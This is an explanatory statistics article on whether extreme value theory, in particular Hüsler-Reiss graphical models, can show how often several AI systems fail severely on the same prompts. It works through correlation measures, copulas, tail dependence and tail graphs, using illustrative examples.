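# Can Hüsler-Reiss graphical models show which AI systems fail severely together?

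## What does correlation leave out when several AI systems fail together?

A Hüsler-Reiss graphical model describes how several quantities reach extreme values together. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large observations. It produces a graph in which each node is a quantity and the links show how the quantities depend on one another when they are extreme. Statisticians have applied such models to river floods and financial markets, and in *Graphical models for multivariate extremes*, Engelke, Hentschel and colleagues (2024) fitted them to flight delays at US airports.

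The same question arises for AI systems. Several language models given the same prompts will each get some of them badly wrong, and it matters a lot whether they get the same ones wrong. No published work appears to have fitted a Hüsler-Reiss graph to AI failures, so we have to judge the idea by the statistics behind it and by other measurements of joint failure, mainly correlation.

The data for any such analysis form a table in which each row is a prompt, each column is a system, and each cell records how that system did on that prompt. Some evaluations record only pass or fail, usually as 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. Others give a severity score, which is higher for worse answers. The invented table below has both, with severity scored from 0 to 100 and a score of 50 or more counted as a failure.

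| Prompt | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a recipe to metric units | 3 (pass) | 8 (pass) | 5 (pass) |
| Give a child's dose of a painkiller | 91 (fail) | 88 (fail) | 12 (pass) |
| Write a script that deletes old log files | 55 (fail) | 20 (pass) | 61 (fail) |
| Cite a court ruling on a point of law | 30 (pass) | 52 (fail) | 97 (fail) |

A joint failure is a prompt on which two or more systems fail, so the last three rows are joint failures. The all-fail rate is the share of prompts on which every system in the pool fails, and here it is zero. Pass/fail marks discard much of the information in the scores. For example, system C gets the same mark for a 61 and a 97.

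People who take a majority vote among models, have one model review another's work, or keep a second system as a backup are counting on the systems to fail on different prompts. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that a router (software that picks one model for each query), a vote, or a cascade (a cheap model first, then a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain) can only return an answer that some model in the pool gave. The accuracy of these three methods therefore cannot exceed one minus the all-fail rate, the share of queries that every model gets wrong. Evaluators more often report the average correlation between pairs of systems, which earlier work on more than 350 models found to be substantial.

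### Two correlations for pass/fail marks

The Pearson correlation of two columns is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. For 0/1 marks it reduces to

(p_AB − p_A p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the two failure rates and p_AB is the share of prompts on which both systems fail. The numerator is the excess of joint failures over what two independent systems would produce.

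When each response is marked 0 or 1, the Pearson correlation between two systems' failures cannot reach 1 unless they fail at the same rate. Suppose system A fails 10% of prompts, system B fails 1%, and A fails every prompt that B fails. The overlap is as large as it can be, yet the correlation is only 0.30.

The tetrachoric correlation avoids the problem by assuming that a hidden, normally distributed variable lies behind each mark, and that the system fails when this variable crosses a threshold. Each system's failure rate sets its threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the hidden variables that reproduces the observed share of joint failures. For A and B, it is 1.

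Confusing the two coefficients can badly distort estimates of how often all the models fail together. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 67 models had an average Pearson correlation of 0.53 and an average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78. Chen put each figure into a statistical model with hidden normal variables and a single common factor, which requires the tetrachoric correlation. The predicted all-fail rate was 0.16% with the Pearson figure and 2.1% with the tetrachoric, a thirteenfold difference. An earlier version of Chen's analysis had confused the two coefficients.

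### Three systems, identical correlations

With more than two systems, even the right coefficient for each pair doesn't determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three systems each fail 10% of prompts, and each pair fails together on 2%. If the systems were independent, each pair would fail together on 1%, so the Pearson correlation of every pair is (0.02 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.11. The tetrachoric correlation is about 0.26. Here are two pools of systems that fit this description, each run on 1,000 prompts.

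| Number of systems failing | Prompts, first pool | Prompts, second pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 740 |
| Exactly one | 180 | 240 |
| Exactly two | 60 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 20 |

In both pools, each system fails 100 prompts and each pair of systems shares 20 failures. All three systems fail together on none of the prompts in one pool and on 2% of them in the other. This rate cannot exceed 2%, because any prompt that all three systems fail is also among the 20 failures shared by each pair. Mixing the two pools in suitable proportions gives any rate between 0 and 2%.

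Which pool is better depends on the use. A backup arrangement that tries the systems in turn and can recognise a correct answer always succeeds with the first pool but fails on 20 prompts with the second. A two-out-of-three vote works better with the second pool, where it lacks a correct majority on 20 prompts, compared with 60 in the first. A buyer who knew only the failure rates and pairwise correlations could not tell the two pools apart.

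Chen states that for three or more systems, distributions of failures can agree on all failure rates and all pairwise correlations, Pearson and tetrachoric alike, and still differ in how often all the systems fail together. The mathematics is classical, as Chen says. Three systems can produce eight patterns of pass and fail, whose probabilities must add to one, so describing their distribution takes seven numbers. The three failure rates and the three rates at which pairs fail together supply six, and the rate at which all three fail is the seventh. With ten systems, the distribution takes 1,023 numbers, and the individual and pairwise rates supply only 55.

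The hidden-normal model behind the tetrachoric correlation gives a single all-fail rate for the three systems, about 0.6%, but that figure comes from the assumption of normality. The pairwise data are equally compatible with a rate of zero and with one more than three times as high.

### Ranks, copulas and the tail

With severity scores, we can raise the threshold and check whether two systems that often do somewhat badly together also do very badly together. Raw scores are hard to compare across systems because one system's scores may be bunched together and another's spread out. Statisticians therefore replace each score with its rank among that system's own scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that 0.99 marks the boundary of that system's worst 1% of prompts.

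The copula is the joint distribution of these rescaled ranks, so it keeps everything in the original joint distribution except the scales of the individual variables. By a 1959 theorem of Abe Sklar, any joint distribution splits into the separate distributions of its variables and a copula. Müller (2026) gives a short proof in *An Introduction to Copulas*. Rescaling a score in any way that preserves its order does not change the copula, but it can change the Pearson correlation. If X is a normal variable and Y is its cube, their ranks agree perfectly, but their Pearson correlation is 0.77.

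Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only when the variables are continuous. Pass/fail marks in AI evaluations take only two values, so many copulas fit the same table of marks. The tetrachoric correlation assumes the normal copula.

The tail of a copula has its own summary. Pick a level q, such as 0.99, and take the prompts on which system A's rank exceeds q. On some fraction of them system B's rank exceeds q too. The tail dependence coefficient, written χ, is the limit of that fraction as q approaches 1:

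χ = lim P(B's rank > q | A's rank > q) as q → 1.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) calls the two variables asymptotically dependent if χ is above zero and asymptotically independent if it equals zero. Because χ measures each system against its own distribution, it does not reflect that a careless system's worst 1% may be disastrous while a careful system's is mild.

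### A pair with correlation 0.8

Two systems can be strongly correlated and still have a χ of zero. Suppose their severity scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.8, which most people would call strong. Müller compares such a pair with one that has a Gumbel copula, adjusted so that both pairs have a Kendall's tau of 0.59. Kendall's tau is the probability that two randomly drawn prompts come in the same order for both systems, minus the probability that they come in opposite orders. The table gives the chance that one system exceeds a threshold given that the other does, calculated from Müller's formulas, with an independent pair for comparison.

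| Threshold (own quantile) | Independent pair | Normal pair | Gumbel pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Limit (χ) | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

At the 90% threshold, the normal and Gumbel pairs are fairly similar. Out of 100,000 prompts, 10,000 are in system A's worst tenth. About 5,600 of those are also in system B's worst tenth for the normal pair, and about 6,900 for the Gumbel pair. At the 99.9% threshold, 26 of system A's worst 100 prompts are also among system B's worst 100 for the normal pair, and 67 for the Gumbel pair.

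The normal pair's figure falls as the threshold t rises because system B has to exceed its expected score by more to reach t alongside system A. With both scores measured in standard deviations above average, B's score on a prompt where A scores exactly t is normal with mean 0.8t and standard deviation 0.6. To reach t as well, B must score 0.2t above that mean, which is t/3 times that standard deviation. This multiple is 0.43 at the 90% threshold, where t is 1.28, and 1.03 at the 99.9% threshold, where t is 3.09. Some of A's scores are well above t, which makes B more likely to exceed t too, but normal tails thin out so quickly that A's typical excess over t shrinks as t rises.

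For a general correlation ρ, the hurdle is t√[(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]. This is a positive multiple of t whenever ρ is below 1, so the chance goes to zero as t grows. Masaaki Sibuya observed this in 1960, according to *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012). The decline can be very slow. A formula in *Assessing extremal dependence of North Sea storm severity* (Kereszturi, Tawn and Jonathan, 2016) implies that the chance at a one-in-x level shrinks like x to the power −(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), apart from a slowly varying factor. With ρ at 0.8, the exponent is −1/9.

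For the Gumbel pair, the chance that both ranks stay below q is q^a, where a is about 1.33 at this strength of dependence. The chance that both exceed q is then 1 − 2q + q^a, which is approximately (2 − a)(1 − q) when q is close to 1. Dividing by 1 − q, the chance that a given rank exceeds q, gives the chance that one rank exceeds q when the other does. This is about 2 − a, or 0.67, however close q is to 1.

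Suppose each system's score is the sum of a difficulty that both systems share and bad luck specific to that system. If both parts are normally distributed, A's own bad luck usually accounts for a fixed proportion of an extreme score for A, and B does not share that part. If the shared difficulty instead has a heavier tail than the luck (an exponential distribution, say), a sufficiently extreme score is almost all shared difficulty. B's score then differs from A's by an amount that no longer grows with the threshold, and the chance that B exceeds the threshold when A does levels off.

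### What the bulk of the data can hide

A correlation computed over all prompts is a bulk correlation. Every prompt has equal weight in a rank correlation, so ordinary cases dominate it and the worst 1% can behave in almost any way without changing it much. Even zero correlation doesn't rule out extremes that occur together. Kereszturi and colleagues mention the ARCH and GARCH time-series models, common in finance, in which successive values are uncorrelated but extreme ones cluster.

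Wave heights at neighbouring points in the North Sea show how much the choice of model can matter. At a typical location, waves exceed about 15.5 metres once in a hundred years. If one location experiences such waves, the median height at a neighbouring one is also about 15.5 metres under strong asymptotic dependence, but about 13.5 metres under a normal model with correlation 0.8. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and rating agencies priced pools of mortgages with the normal copula. According to Müller, its near-independence in the tail led them to severely understate the probability of joint defaults.

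An engineer who wrongly assumes asymptotic dependence will overestimate the joint risk and pay for unnecessary strength. For the North Sea data, Kereszturi and colleagues judged asymptotic independence the more plausible description in most cases. Joint failures can still matter when χ is zero, as it is for the normal pair in the table. At the one-in-a-thousand level, those two systems fail together 260 times as often as independent ones would. If the chance of one system failing given that the other does levelled off at 0.1, the pair would count as asymptotically dependent but be less dangerous at that level. An evaluator concerned with a particular severity may therefore find the chance at that severity more useful than the limit.

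The two examples show separate problems. The three-system example doesn't involve the tail, since the threshold is fixed, but the pairwise figures don't determine how the three systems behave together. The comparison of the normal and Gumbel pairs involves only two systems, and the bulk of their joint distribution doesn't determine its tail. Replacing correlation with χ for every pair addresses the tail, but it settles the behaviour of larger groups only when every pair is asymptotically independent. The whole group is then asymptotically independent too, because three systems cannot fail together more often than any two of them do. De Carvalho and Ramos note that in other cases, not much can be inferred about triples from pairs.

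Both difficulties disappear if we assume that the scores are jointly normal, because the averages, spreads and correlations then determine every probability, for any group of systems and any threshold. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, call linear correlation a natural measure for normal risks and the wider elliptical family, and use counterexamples to show how beliefs formed in those cases fail for other distributions. The Hüsler-Reiss family comes from changing one assumption about the normal distribution. Liao, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Bivariate Normal Copula*, explain that Hüsler and Reiss let the correlation depend on the sample size, and the tail can then become dependent. The family still has one parameter for each pair of variables, so what it implies about three or more systems failing together follows from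 the form of the model, much as the 0.6% did above.

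## What is the Hüsler-Reiss distribution, and where does it come from?

In *Maxima of normal random vectors* (1989), Hüsler and Reiss studied the largest values in samples from a joint normal distribution and found a new family of limit distributions. Statisticians now use the family mainly for exceedances, the observations in which at least one variable passes a high threshold. For AI systems, these would be the prompts on which at least one system does extremely badly. The theory requires continuous measurements, so everything below assumes severity scores rather than pass/fail marks.

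### A common scale

The first step puts all the systems on one scale. If a fraction p of a system's scores are at least as bad as a given score, that score gets the value 1/p, so a one-in-a-hundred bad answer has the value 100. In symbols, X = 1/(1 − F(S)), where S is the severity score and F is the system's own distribution function. X follows the standard Pareto distribution, which means that P(X > x) = 1/x for every x above 1.

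In practice, rescaled ranks replace F(S), so with 10,000 prompts, X is about 1,000 for a system's tenth-worst answer. Many papers instead use log X, which follows the standard exponential distribution.

### Regular variation and the exponent measure

Let X now stand for the whole vector of values (X₁, …, X_d) that d systems get on one randomly drawn prompt. The central assumption, multivariate regular variation, is that the pattern of joint extremes settles into a fixed shape as the extremes become rarer. Formally, there is a measure Λ, the exponent measure, such that

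n P(X/n ∈ A) → Λ(A) as n → ∞

for any reasonably regular set A that stays away from the origin. The left-hand side is the expected number of prompts, out of n, whose values land in A after division by n. If A is the region where system 1's value exceeds 1, then Λ(A) is 1, because on average one prompt in n has a value above n. If A is the region where systems 1 and 2 both exceed 1, then Λ(A) is their tail dependence coefficient χ. The exponent measure is not a probability distribution. Its total mass is infinite, because more and more points crowd towards the origin as n grows.

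The limit also implies that Λ(tA) = Λ(A)/t for any positive t, a scaling rule called homogeneity. This rule allows extrapolation to events rarer than any in the data. Suppose that, out of 100,000 prompts, 620 are among the worst 1,000 for both of two systems, and that the limit is already a good approximation at that level. Then about 62 prompts should be among the worst 100 for both, and about 6 among the worst 10. A normal pair with a correlation below 1 also satisfies regular variation, but its exponent measure is zero on every region where both values are large, so the limit doesn't show how quickly joint extremes become rarer as the threshold rises.

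### Points, maxima and exceedances

In their review of the field, Engelke and colleagues describe three limits that lead to Λ. These limits are equivalent because each determines Λ and therefore the other two.

In the point-process view, each prompt is a point at X/n. As n grows, the points away from the origin converge to a Poisson process with intensity Λ. In this limit, the number of points in a region A has a Poisson distribution with mean Λ(A), and the counts in separate regions are independent.

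The block-maximum view takes each system's largest value over the n prompts and divides it by n. The vector of maxima converges to a random vector Z with

P(Z ≤ z) = exp{−V(z)},

where V(z) is the Λ-measure of the region in which at least one system i exceeds its limit z_i. This follows from the Poisson process: the maxima all stay below z when no point falls in that region, and a Poisson count with mean V(z) is zero with probability exp{−V(z)}. Distributions of this kind are max-stable, which means that taking the maximum of several independent copies changes only the scale.

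In the third view, we keep only the prompts on which at least one system's value exceeds a high threshold u, and divide all the values by u. As u rises, the rescaled values converge to a vector Y with the multivariate Pareto distribution. This distribution is given by P(Y ∈ A) = Λ(A)/V(1), where 1 is the vector of ones.

Graphical models work best with exceedances. A graphical model needs one variable per node, but the Poisson process is a random set of points with no such list of variables. The maxima form a vector, but they can combine answers to different prompts. System A's worst answer may come from a medical question and system B's from a legal one. Papastathopoulos and Strokorb also proved in 2016 that if two components of a max-stable vector with a positive continuous density are conditionally independent given the others, they are unconditionally independent. A graph of such maxima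 therefore cannot show two systems that depend on each other only through a third.

Each exceedance keeps the values for one prompt together, and the density of Y is proportional to that of Λ. With two systems, Y lies in an L-shaped region because at least one of the two values must exceed 1. Ordinary conditional independence makes no sense on such a region, so Engelke and Hitz (2018), in *Graphical Models for Extremes*, consider Y only where one chosen component exceeds 1, and do this for each component in turn.

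### Normal vectors whose correlation rises to 1

Hüsler and Reiss took the block-maximum route. Because any fixed correlation below 1 leads to asymptotic independence, they gave each sample size n its own correlation ρ_n and let it rise towards 1. A limit between independence and complete dependence appears when the correlation rises at a particular rate, which Hentschel and Engelke (2026), in *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis*, write as

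(1 − ρ_n) log n → Γ/4,

with Γ a positive number.

A rough calculation explains the rate. The largest of n standard normal values lies near a level b_n, which is about 3.1 for a thousand values and 4.8 for a million, and which grows like √(2 log n). Normal tails thin out faster the further out one goes, and near b_n the chance of exceeding a score falls by a factor of e each time the score rises by 1/b_n. A score S in that area therefore has a log Pareto value of about log n + b_n(S − b_n). For two systems with scores S₁ and S₂, the log Pareto values differ by about b_n(S₁ − S₂). The variance of S₁ − S₂ is 2(1 − ρ_n), so the variance of the difference is

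2(1 − ρ_n) b_n² ≈ 4(1 − ρ_n) log n.

Under Hüsler and Reiss's condition, this variance converges to Γ. If the correlation is fixed, the variance grows without limit, and prompts that are extreme for one system become less and less extreme for the other. If the correlation approaches 1 faster than the condition specifies, the variance shrinks to zero and the two systems' extremes coincide.

For two variables, the limit theorem in *Maxima of normal random vectors* becomes, on the Pareto scale,

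V(z₁, z₂) = (1/z₁) Φ(√Γ/2 + log(z₂/z₁)/√Γ) + (1/z₂) Φ(√Γ/2 + log(z₁/z₂)/√Γ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With d variables, each pair i and j has its own limit Γ_ij, and these numbers form a matrix.

The Hüsler-Reiss family is derived by letting correlation rise with the number of prompts. No evaluator has data like that, but the family applies more widely. *Maxima of independent, non-identically distributed Gaussian vectors* (Engelke, Kabluchko and Schlather, 2012) lists other distributions that lead to the same limits when their dependence strengthens in a similar way, including some elliptical distributions and multivariate chi-squared ones. A mechanism that stays the same as the number of prompts grows can also lead to these limits, as the structure of a single extreme event shows.

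### One shared shock plus normal noise

Consider only the prompts on which system k is extreme. In the limit, the log values of all the systems on such a prompt are

log Y_i = E + W_i.

Here E is a standard exponential variable common to all the systems, and W_i is system i's departure from system k, so W_k is zero. The departures are independent of E. Engelke, Malinowski and colleagues (2012), in *Estimation of Hüsler-Reiss distributions and Brown-Resnick processes*, proved that they are jointly normal, with mean −Γ_ik/2 and covariances

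Σ^(k)_ij = ½(Γ_ik + Γ_jk − Γ_ij).

The variance of log Y_i − log Y_j is therefore Γ_ij, whichever system k was chosen. The matrix Γ is called the extremal variogram, and a small Γ_ij means that the values for systems i and j stay close together during extremes.

The departures have a negative mean because every system must be extreme equally often on the common scale. This requires e^(W_i) to average exactly 1, so a normal W_i with variance Γ_ik must have mean −Γ_ik/2. If Γ = 1 and a prompt is a one-in-a-thousand failure for system A, its median rarity for system B is about one in 607. In roughly two cases out of three, its rarity for B lies between one in 223 and one in 1,649.

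*Directional variograms for multivariate extremes* (Hentschel, Röttger and colleagues, 2026) shows that every multivariate Pareto distribution splits into a standard exponential variable (the shared shock) and an independent vector of departures. Finding a shared shock in data would therefore not be evidence for the Hüsler-Reiss family in particular. The Hüsler-Reiss family assumes that the departures are normal.

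The earlier example of shared difficulty plus luck is a fixed mechanism that produces the family if the difficulty is exponential with mean m and the luck is normal. The joint extremes then follow a Hüsler-Reiss distribution in which Γ_ij is the variance of the difference in luck between systems i and j, divided by m². If the luck is independent across systems and has standard deviation m, Γ is 2 for every pair. Two such systems have an ordinary correlation of only 0.5 but a χ of 0.48, whereas the normal pair with correlation 0.8 had a χ of zero.

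### From Γ to χ

The shared-shock form gives χ in a few lines. Given that system A is extreme, system B is extreme too if E + W is above zero, where W is normal with mean −Γ/2 and variance Γ. When W is positive this always happens, and W is positive with probability 1 − Φ(√Γ/2). When W equals some negative number −w, it happens if E exceeds w, which has probability e^(−w). Averaging over the negative values of W contributes another 1 − Φ(√Γ/2). Adding the two parts gives

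χ = 2 − 2Φ(√Γ/2),

the formula in Capel, Demangeot and colleagues (2026), in *Inference for Hüsler-Reiss block models*. The table lists some values, together with the correlation that Hüsler and Reiss's construction needs at two sample sizes, calculated as 1 − Γ/(4 log n).

| Γ | χ | Correlation at n = 1,000 | Correlation at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.928 | 0.964 |
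| 4 | 0.32 | 0.855 | 0.928 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.674 | 0.837 |

As Γ falls to zero, χ rises to 1, and as Γ grows without limit, χ falls to zero.

Normal data with a fixed correlation have no finite Γ, although a finite sample can easily appear to have one. For the normal pair with correlation 0.8, the chance that one system exceeds its 90% threshold when the other does is the same as for a Hüsler-Reiss pair with Γ = 1.3. At the 99% threshold the matching Γ is 3.1, and at 99.9% it is 5.0. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds about 4 × 0.2 × log 10, or 1.8, so the matching Γ grows without limit. An analyst who fitted the Hüsler-Reiss family to such data at a single threshold would get a plausible Γ but would overestimate joint failures at every more extreme level.

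### The density and its two matrices

The density of the exponent measure follows from the shared-shock form. For any reference system k, it is

λ(y) = y_k⁻² × ∏_{i≠k} y_i⁻¹ × φ(w; Σ^(k)), with w_i = log(y_i/y_k) + Γ_ik/2,

where φ(w; Σ) is the density at w of a normal vector with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The factor y_k⁻² is the Pareto density of system k, the normal density belongs to the departures, and the factors y_i⁻¹ come from the change from logarithms back to the Pareto scale. Engelke and Hitz point out that the result is the same for every k, although the formula seems to single one system out. Dividing λ by V(1) gives the density of Y. For two systems, V(1) is 2Φ(√Γ/2), which is 1.38 when Γ = 1. Both systems are then extreme on 0.62/1.38, or 45%, of the prompts on which at least one is.

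The matrix Γ has to be symmetric, with zeros on its diagonal, and it has to satisfy aᵀΓa < 0 for every non-zero vector a whose entries add up to zero. The last condition ensures that variances are positive, because for such a vector, −½aᵀΓa is the variance of the weighted sum a₁ log Y₁ + … + a_d log Y_d during an extreme event.

*Algebraic statistics of Hüsler-Reiss graphical models in multivariate extremes* (Améndola, Coons and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent geometric description, in which each system is a point and the entries of Γ are the squared distances between points. The d points form a simplex (a triangle for three systems, a tetrahedron for four), so the distances constrain one another. If Γ is 1 for systems A and B and 1 for B and C, then A and C are less than 2 apart, so their Γ is below 4 and their χ is above 0.32. The laws of probability alone would allow a χ as low as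 0.23.

The second matrix, the Hüsler-Reiss precision matrix Θ, contains the same information in a form that suits graphs. Hentschel, Engelke and Segers (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Hüsler–Reiss Graphical Models Through Matrix Completions*, introduced it and showed that

Θ = (P(−Γ/2)P)⁺, with P = I − 11ᵀ/d.

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of d ones, and 1ᵀ is the same column written as a row, so 11ᵀ is a d × d matrix of ones. Multiplying a matrix by P on both sides centres it, which makes every row and every column sum to zero. The raised plus sign denotes the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. For a symmetric matrix, the pseudoinverse keeps the eigenvectors, replaces each non-zero eigenvalue with its reciprocal and leaves the zero eigenvalues unchanged.

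For example, suppose there are three systems, A, B and C, and Γ is 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C. Halving Γ, changing its sign and centring it gives the matrix on the left. Its pseudoinverse is Θ, on the right.

| | A | B | C | | Θ: A | Θ: B | Θ: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5/9 | −1/9 | −4/9 | | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | −1/9 | 2/9 | −1/9 | | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **C** | −4/9 | −1/9 | 5/9 | | 0 | −1 | 1 |

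The left-hand matrix has eigenvalues 1, 1/3 and 0, and Θ has eigenvalues 1, 3 and 0. The entry of Θ for A and C is zero, so the tail graph has no edge between them, even though their χ is 0.48. In the geometric picture, the triangle has a right angle at B.

The left-hand matrix is a covariance matrix. If we condition on the average of the log values being above zero, instead of on one system being extreme, the log values are again a shared exponential shock plus normal departures. These departures sum to zero across the systems, and their covariance matrix is P(−Γ/2)P. Θ is called a precision matrix because, in ordinary statistics, that is the name for the inverse of a covariance matrix.

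### Why it is the normal distribution of extremes

Written in terms of the log values x, the density of the exponent measure is proportional to

exp{−½(x − μ)ᵀ Θ (x − μ) − x̄},

where x̄ is the average of the d log values and μ = −PΓ1/(2d). Apart from the term x̄, this is the formula for a normal density with precision matrix Θ.

One number for each pair of variables determines the whole dependence structure, just as a correlation matrix does for normal variables. The extremes of any subset of the variables also follow a Hüsler-Reiss distribution, with the matching part of Γ as its parameter (Devriendt, Echave-Sustaeta Rodríguez and Röttger, 2026, *Extremal conditional independence for Hüsler-Reiss distributions via modular functions*). An evaluator could therefore drop a system from the pool without recalculating the rest of Γ. When some of the log values are known and at least one of them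 is extreme, the others are jointly normal. In 2023 Michaël Lalancette proved that no other multivariate Pareto family has a density made up entirely of interactions between pairs.

Relying on pairs is convenient but a strong assumption. If three systems have Γ = 1 for every pair, every χ is 0.62. When one system is extreme, the chance that the other two are both extreme could then be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.62. Under the Hüsler-Reiss distribution, it is 0.49. Pairwise data cannot confirm that figure, just as they could not confirm the all-fail rate of 0.6% under the hidden-normal model.

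The Hüsler-Reiss density differs from a normal density in how it responds to a shared shock. If every log value rises by the same amount t, the event is larger but its pattern across the systems is unchanged, and homogeneity requires the density to fall by a factor of e^(−t). The term x̄ produces that factor, so the quadratic part must stay the same, which is only possible if every row of Θ sums to zero. Θ therefore has rank d − 1 and no ordinary inverse, whereas the precision matrix of a non-degenerate normal distribution always has one. The off-diagonal entries of Θ also determine its diagonal, because each diagonal entry must cancel the rest of its row.

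A second difference is that a normal vector can have independent components, in which case every off-diagonal entry of its precision matrix is zero. In a Hüsler-Reiss model, no system can have only zeros off the diagonal in its row of Θ, because the diagonal entry would then have to be zero too, and the rank would fall below d − 1. Every Γ_ij is finite, so every pair has a χ above zero. A pool with even one pair of asymptotically independent systems therefore falls outside the family.

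## What does an edge in a tail graph mean?

In the three-system example above, the entry of Θ for systems A and C was zero, so the tail graph had no edge between them. Their χ was still 0.48, which means that when A does extremely badly on a prompt, C does too almost half the time. The missing edge means that once we know B's score on an extreme prompt, learning A's score doesn't change what we should expect of C.

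### Ordinary conditional independence

Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third if the same holds once we know the third. In terms of densities, A and C are conditionally independent given B when

f(a, b, c) = f(a, b) f(b, c) / f(b).

Independence and conditional independence don't imply each other. *Conditional independence among max-stable laws* (Papastathopoulos and Strokorb, 2015) illustrates this with sums. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be independent standard normal variables, and let X₄ = X₁ + X₂ and X₅ = X₁ + X₂ + X₃. Then X₁ and X₅ are correlated, because X₁ is part of X₅. But they are conditionally independent given X₄, because once we know X₄, the only uncertainty left in X₅ is X₃, which is independent of X₁ and X₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent, but they are dependent given X₅, because when we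 know the sum, a high X₁ makes a low X₂ more likely.

An ordinary graphical model has one node per variable and no edge between two variables that are conditionally independent given all the others. For normal variables, those are the pairs with a zero in the precision matrix.

### Why extremes need another definition

For maxima, as mentioned above, conditional independence implies full independence. The proof goes as follows.

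Suppose the maxima of A and C are conditionally independent given B's. Papastathopoulos and Strokorb turn this condition into an equation that sets exp{d(z)} equal to a ratio of terms made up of derivatives of V. The exponent d(z) is the Λ-measure of the region where A and C exceed their limits z_A and z_C but B stays below z_B. By homogeneity, dividing all the limits by t multiplies d by t. If d were positive, exp{d(z)} would grow exponentially in t, but the ratio grows no faster than a power of t, so d must be zero. A and C therefore never exceed their limits together unless B exceeds its own, however high we set B's limit. This is only possible if A and C have no joint extremes, which makes their maxima independent.

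The proof requires a positive continuous density, which Hüsler-Reiss maxima have. Those maxima are always dependent, so no two of them can be conditionally independent given the rest, and a graph of them would connect every pair.

Exceedances raise a different problem because a prompt enters the sample only if at least one system passes the threshold. If A and B both stayed below it on a sampled prompt, C must have passed it. This selection alone makes A's score informative about C's, even when we know B's. In mathematical terms, the support of the distribution is not a product space, which means that the possible scores for one system depend on the scores of the others.

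### Independence once one system is extreme

Engelke and Hitz removed the selection effect by keeping only the prompts on which one chosen system is extreme. The other systems can then take any value, so ordinary conditional independence makes sense again. A and C are extremally conditionally independent given B if they are conditionally independent given B separately on the prompts where A is extreme, on those where B is extreme, and on those where C is extreme.

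Checking only the prompts where B is extreme turns out to be enough. The definition is also equivalent to

λ(a, b, c) = λ(a, b) λ(b, c) / λ(b),

which has the same form as the ordinary condition but uses the density of the exponent measure.

With more systems, the tail graph omits the edge between two of them when they are extremally conditionally independent given all the others. Call the systems that share an edge with system i its neighbours. According to Hentschel and colleagues, if at least one neighbour is extreme on a prompt, the neighbours' scores predict i's score as well as the scores of all the other systems would. Similarly, if every path between two groups of systems passes through B, the groups are independent once we know that B is extreme and by how much.

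In the Hüsler-Reiss family, we can read the tail graph directly from Θ:

Θ_ij = 0 exactly when i and j are extremally conditionally independent given all the other systems.

The rule follows from the shared-shock form. On prompts where system k is extreme, the other systems' departures from k are jointly normal. Deleting row k and column k from Θ gives the ordinary precision matrix of those departures, where a zero means that two departures are conditionally independent given the rest. Engelke and Hitz worked with these smaller matrices, one for each k, and showed that they agree wherever they overlap. The matrix for k shows k's own edges only indirectly, through its row sums. Hentschel and colleagues then introduced the single matrix Θ, which shows every edge directly.

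### A chain of three systems

The example's tail graph is the chain A–B–C, with Γ = 1 on each link and Γ = 2 between A and C.

Deleting B's row and column from Θ leaves the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the departures of A and C from B are independent. If a prompt is a one-in-1,000 failure for B, the median rarity of C's answer is one in 607, whether A's answer was a one-in-100 or a one-in-10,000 failure.

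If we don't know B's score, A's score helps predict C's. C's median rarity is one in 368 when A's answer is a one-in-1,000 failure, and one in 3,679 when A's answer is a one-in-10,000 failure.

Améndola and colleagues show that a three-system graph has no edge between A and C exactly when Γ(AC) = Γ(AB) + Γ(BC). The table keeps Γ(AB) and Γ(BC) at 1 and varies Γ(AC). The edge weight is −Θ(AC). The last two columns give C's median rarity on a prompt that is a one-in-1,000 failure for B.

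| Γ(AC) | χ for A and C | Edge weight | C's median rarity if A's is 1 in 100 | C's median rarity if A's is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 2/3 | 1 in 246 | 1 in 779 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0 (no edge) | 1 in 607 | 1 in 607 |
| 3 | 0.39 | −2/3 | 1 in 1,494 | 1 in 472 |

Even when we know B's answer, a worse answer from A predicts a worse answer from C in the first row and a better one in the last row. A and C have an edge in the last row, yet they fail together less often than the pair without an edge. So whether two systems share an edge doesn't show how often they fail together.

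In any graph without loops, including longer chains, the Γ between two systems is the sum of the Γ values along the path between them. In a chain of five systems with Γ = 1 on each link, the two end systems have Γ = 4 and χ = 0.32. According to Engelke and colleagues, this addition rule holds even without the Hüsler-Reiss assumption, as long as the variances in Γ are finite.

An electrical network illustrates how Γ and Θ are related. If each edge is a wire whose conductance is the edge weight, Γ_ij is the effective resistance between nodes i and j. The chain has two wires of resistance 1 in series, so the resistance between A and C is 2. In the first row of the table, each of the three wires has a resistance of 1.5. The direct wire between A and C is in parallel with the route through B, which has a resistance of 3, so the effective resistance between A and C is 1.

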